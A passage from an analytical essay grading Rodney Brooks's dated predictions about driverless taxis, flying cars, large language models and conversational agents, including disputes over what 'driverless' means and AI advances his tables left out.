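- the useful language models will be those that can explain which data led to their answers, and developers will surround them with mechanisms to control them.

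None of the five predictions has its own date. In January 2026 Brooks explained that they are about whether certain things will happen between 2026 and 2035, not when. Readers will therefore have far fewer dates to check than they had in the 2018 tables. A third company building a large driverless taxi business in the US would immediately count against the self-driving prediction. Most of the others depend on words that Brooks will have to interpret. He has already said that robot hands could improve "markedly" by 2036 and still be pathetic compared with human hands, so he could claim to be right whether the decade brings rapid progress or hardly any.

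## Disputed grades and advances the tables left out

Some of Brooks's grades depend more on what he meant by a word, most importantly "driverless", than on what happened. In 2018 he gave NET 2032 for a driverless taxi service in a major US city that let passengers choose where to get in and out, even if it covered only part of the city. By January 2025 he was a regular customer of a San Francisco service that looked very much like that.

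### What counts as driverless

Brooks did not define "driverless" in the 2018 post, but he insisted on viable businesses rather than demonstrations. He also mentioned a tweet that called Waymo's empty cars in Phoenix the first "driverless driverless cars", a joke that depends on "driverless" meaning that nobody is at the wheel.

A year later he was more explicit. In a note beside a different row, on taxis with fixed pick-up points, Brooks wrote that truly driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". Every service he knew of still had safety drivers on board, so he did not invent this condition to escape a bad grade. But Waymo uses remote assistance, in which people at a distance advise or direct a car that cannot decide what to do, without steering or braking it. Brooks describes their input as advice that overrides some of the car's algorithms, such as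 an instruction to pull into the next lane and go around a truck that isn't going to move. It is debatable whether giving such advice counts as "operating" the car. By January 2022 Brooks had settled the question in his own favour, writing that in 2018 the term had meant nobody "in the loop at a company office".

Brooks did not always apply that test. In May 2022 he took three rides in one evening with Cruise, General Motors' taxi company, and in January 2023 he still called the service "truly driverless". In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that its cars had remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Brooks wrote that he was embarrassed to have been fooled. The discovery also helped his record, because he had thought the event he dated NET 2032 was getting close.

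In January 2025 Brooks introduced a category he calls "hemming and hawing" for events that look like something he said would take much longer, but that companies have not delivered in the form people expected, usually because humans are working behind the scenes. He put Waymo's San Francisco service in this category. He conceded that it "looks and feels like" his prediction, eight years early, but objected that people were still in the loop. He also complained that the car sometimes drops him half a block from home, even in the rain. That complaint is a weak defence, because the earlier table row was about marked stops like those for buses, which Waymo's passengers don't need.

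Brooks seems to treat the grade as settled, although the new category could have left it open. In July 2026 he wrote of such cases, "I do want to claim accuracy in my predictions." He also counted six open self-driving dates between 2031 and 2045, although his table has seven. He presumably left out NET 2032. Even by his own definition, it is too soon to count that prediction as accurate, because a taxi that needs no remote help could still appear in 2029.

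The flying car, his other example of hemming and hawing, is much easier to judge than the taxis because he described it in more detail. Companies now use the term for electric aircraft that take off vertically and cannot drive on a road. In January 2026 Brooks described a Wall Street Journal reporter who needed seven days of training to fly a one-seater and wore a surplus flight suit to protect his clothes from vomit. The one-seater clearly does not meet Brooks's 2018 definition, which called for a few hours of training and office clothes.

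### Is the bar too high?

In a Hacker News thread about Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a user called sashank_1509 argued that probably nothing Waymo did would count as self-driving to Brooks. Brooks had cited reports of an intervention every one to two miles. The user had heard from friends that the figure was more than 100 miles, and suspected that even 1,000 would not satisfy Brooks. Americans drove about 3.26 trillion miles in 2024, so at that rate Brooks could still object to 3.26 billion interventions a year.

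Neither mileage figure comes from Waymo, and second-hand reports are poor evidence for either side. But the critic is right that Brooks has never named a rate of intervention he would accept. Taken strictly, his standard allows no interventions at all. A car could meet that standard, but one call for help in a million miles would disqualify a taxi.

Brooks replies that he was answering particular promises. The forecasts he collected in 2017 were for Level 4 or Level 5 cars. On the industry's scale, a Level 4 car needs no human to take over within set limits of area and weather, and a Level 5 car has no such limits. Brooks argues that a car that calls a person when it gets stuck looks like Level 4 from outside but is somewhat less. He grants that calling for help is different from a driver taking back the wheel, so one could argue that nobody has "taken over".

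He has a better argument about money. Driverless taxis were attractive because nobody had to pay a driver, and remote staff reduce that saving, which makes it harder to justify expanding to new cities. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time, through an app called Honk, for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. The car still drives itself, but these payments affect whether it is cheaper than an Uber.

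The estimated cost of remote staff depends on which figure is used. The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, which seems worse than an ordinary taxi. Vogt thought this figure included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars. If each car needs a person's attention 2 to 4 per cent of the time, one person could in principle look after 25 to 50 cars, provided no two cars needed help at once.

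On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections. Three days later, in a statement that Brooks quotes, Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may "request a confirmation check" from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on 20 December, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and Waymo had to pause the service. It described the checks as a precaution from its early deployment and said it was updating the cars to act more decisively in a power cut.

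The blackout is good evidence that the service depended on people that day, but it is less clear that the cars needed them. If Waymo can safely remove most of the checks, the staff were more like an extra safety measure than hidden drivers. Brooks suspects that Waymo is removing a safety feature because the company has too few people to support it.

Brooks is right that companies promised more than they delivered, but that does not make his prediction right. Most readers of the 2018 row would have pictured a passenger getting into an empty car and choosing a destination, and people in San Francisco can do that. His best defence is the requirement that the business make money, though he seldom uses it. Waymo's revenue was running at about $350 million a year in late 2025, and Brooks thinks the company has probably spent well over $10 billion. If Waymo becomes profitable before 2032 while still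 using remote staff, only the 2019 note will keep NET 2032 from getting a red grade.

### Fifty cities

Brooks has relaxed his definition of "driverless" for one date. He gave NET 2028 for driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, and in July 2026 he declared that prediction correct ahead of time. He said he had originally meant "really driverless" but would now count services like Waymo's, since "the world has changed out from under me". He still excludes any service with a safety driver in a front seat, such as Tesla's taxis.

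Even so, the prediction holds easily. Waymo served five cities at the end of 2025: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It planned to add Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in 2026, and Brooks expected it to succeed. Amazon's Zoox had small services in San Francisco and Las Vegas. Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to fifty during 2027 to prove Brooks wrong, and he had heard of no such plan. Waymo had also pulled its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. None of the ten cities regularly gets much snow, and as of January 2026 Waymo had not said when it would serve snowier cities.

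Even that count uses a loose standard for serving a city. Brooks reproduces an August 2025 estimate of 800 Waymos in San Francisco and 36 in Atlanta. Riders in Atlanta book through Uber and can state a preference for a Waymo, but they may get a human driver.

Brooks presents the relaxed definition as a concession, and it makes this grade more convincing. But it doesn't put the grade at risk. The original wording said the 50-city service would be like the ten-city one, whose cars would also work with human drivers at other times, so his grade was already defensible on a technicality. The same concession would hurt his grades elsewhere in the table.

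| Taxi prediction | Date | If remote help disqualifies a service | If remote help is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First service, with fixed stops and limited hours | NET 2022 | Right | Wrong if Waymo's 2020 service in Chandler counts |
| Ten major cities | NET 2025 | Right | Right, with three cities at the end of 2024 |
| Fifty of the 100 biggest cities | NET 2028 | Almost certainly right | Almost certainly right |
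| Free choice of pick-up and drop-off | NET 2032 | Still open | Wrong by about eight years, unless the service must also be profitable |

A consistent judge would use the same column throughout. Judged by the right-hand column, Brooks would have been far too pessimistic at least once, but also too optimistic about how quickly the taxis would spread. Waymo was due to reach ten cities about two years after the earliest date he had allowed.

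### The "next big thing"

The grade for AI's "next big thing" depends on what "beyond" means. Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge NET 2023 BY 2027, and added that somebody had already published papers about it. In January 2024 he marked the prediction correct. He identified the next big thing as large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, and the key paper as *Attention Is All You Need*, published in 2017.

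The difficulty is that large language models are deep learning. Brooks himself explains that they are built from the same simple artificial neurons, in many more layers. In January 2022 he listed the candidates as transformers (the design introduced in the 2017 paper), foundation models (large trained models that developers adapt to particular uses) and unsupervised learning. He thought they all derived from deep learning in one way or another. If nothing else came along, he wrote, he would be terribly disappointed and would "probably have to give myself a bad grade". Two years later he gave himself a good grade for transformers without mentioning his earlier remark.

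In January 2023, a month after ChatGPT became famous, Brooks saw "a whiff of possibility" in a different candidate, neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with the older method of programming explicit symbols and rules. He doubted that it would last. He also suggested that ChatGPT itself could be classified as neuro-symbolic. That would have justified the word "beyond", but he did not rely on it when he later claimed the win.

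The best evidence for Brooks is a 2018 exchange in the comments. A reader named Yann objected that deep learning was not going away, just as the idea of a thermal engine had not gone away with steam. Brooks answered that he had not meant it would, only that the hype around it would burst and a new "poster child" for AI would take its place. As a test, he proposed that applicants to the top graduate schools would mention the new thing more often than "Deep Learning". Large language models became that poster child. Brooks gave his answer nearly five years before ChatGPT, so he did not invent the looser reading afterwards.

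The prediction was good as a forecast of fashion. As a forecast of a new technique, it has not come true, though it has until the end of 2027. Brooks was inconsistent, using the first reading in 2018, the second in 2022 and the first again in 2024. He also needs the fashion reading to make sense of an earlier grade. He had decided that the press accepted by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over, but a form of deep learning then became the biggest story in technology.

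The lower bound was also close. Brooks says language models began to enter the field's general awareness in December 2022 and had clearly arrived by March 2023. Someone who dated general agreement a few months earlier would mark NET 2023 wrong. Brooks admits he was "a little lucky" with the year, and luckier still that the paper already existed. But the claim about papers was fairly safe. When a reader asked him in 2019 to name some of them, Brooks laughed off the request. He said researchers publish tens of thousands of AI papers a year, and one of those lines of work would succeed, but nobody could know which.

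### The agent that remembers

Brooks has graded himself more strictly on conversation. He predicted an agent that "carries long term context" and does not easily fall into recognizable, repeated patterns, with a laboratory demonstration NET 2023 and deployment in 2025. In January 2024 he thought half of this had happened. People could now talk to ChatGPT aloud, and it did not repeat itself in obvious ways, but it had no memory beyond the text of the current conversation. In January 2026 he decided he had been too optimistic. He wrote that language models would need an extra mechanism, "some form of episodic memory", and probably continuous updating as well.

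Assistants already had something like the extra mechanism. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, and its rivals added similar features. The software saves notes or searches old conversations, then adds what seems relevant to the model's input. The model itself does not change, so it is not learning from the user in the way Brooks has in mind. But an assistant that can use in October what someone told it in May has long-term context in the ordinary sense, and by that reading his date of 2025 was about right.

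Brooks wants something more, a coherent agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations". That is a reasonable goal, but it is not in the 2018 row. His strict reading counts against him here, although it protects him on the taxis. He seems to consistently ask for more than the technology delivers, rather than choose definitions simply to improve his score. His strictness happens to help him whenever the date is a lower bound.

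### Advances with no row

By late 2026 AI had advanced most in mathematics, programming and scientific research, but the tables have no rows for these fields because of how Brooks chose his milestones. In January 2026 he explained that the capabilities in his AI table were things that simple creatures can do, or that a nine-year-old can do without difficulty. For example, a nine-year-old can climb out of a van with a parcel, find the way up unfamiliar steps and work out how to open the drop box at the top, which robots still cannot do. Mathematics, programming and scientific research take adults years of training, so they fell outside the table.

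Brooks left some subjects out on purpose. In 2019 he told a reader who asked about energy that he made predictions only where he had some expertise. For the same reason, he had dropped a forecast that Bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall to $200. Just after a DeepMind program beat a professional at StarCraft, another reader asked why he had ignored video games. Brooks replied that game playing meant "diddly-squat" for progress in AI. His students' programs had been learning video games in the 1990s.

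Lack of expertise doesn't explain why Brooks's tables left out programming, because he writes compilers, which turn source code into instructions a chip can run. He first used ChatGPT while adapting a compiler to Apple's M1 chips. It told him in detail how to call library functions that did not exist, and when he asked for the documentation, it replied that they did not exist. By January 2026 he had come to accept coding assistants and was recommending a report on them by the computer scientist Peter Norvig, but he called programming a "high impact, but narrow" use.

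"Narrow" was already a doubtful description, and it now looks wrong. The same general-purpose models write software, prove theorems, help to run experiments and hold conversations. These abilities bear on Brooks's 2018 remark, below the AI table, that no general intelligence would suddenly do all sorts of things that humans can, and that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come". He put the field at less than 1 per cent of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, but admitted that he had made the number up.

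The remark has no date, so Brooks has never had to grade it. It has held up well for robots. A machine that vacuums floors cannot help someone out of bed, and his own list of missing home and care robots shows how little one physical skill has carried over to another. The remark has failed for work with text, code and symbols, where a single model now covers many tasks that would each have needed a separate system in 2018.

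In January 2025, Brooks made similar undated claims that AI was not about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists. Those claims are about employment, and they can stay true even if AI takes over much of the work. A dated prediction in his tables of what share of a program AI would write, or of when AI would first prove an important open theorem, would have tested his judgement where AI was moving fastest.
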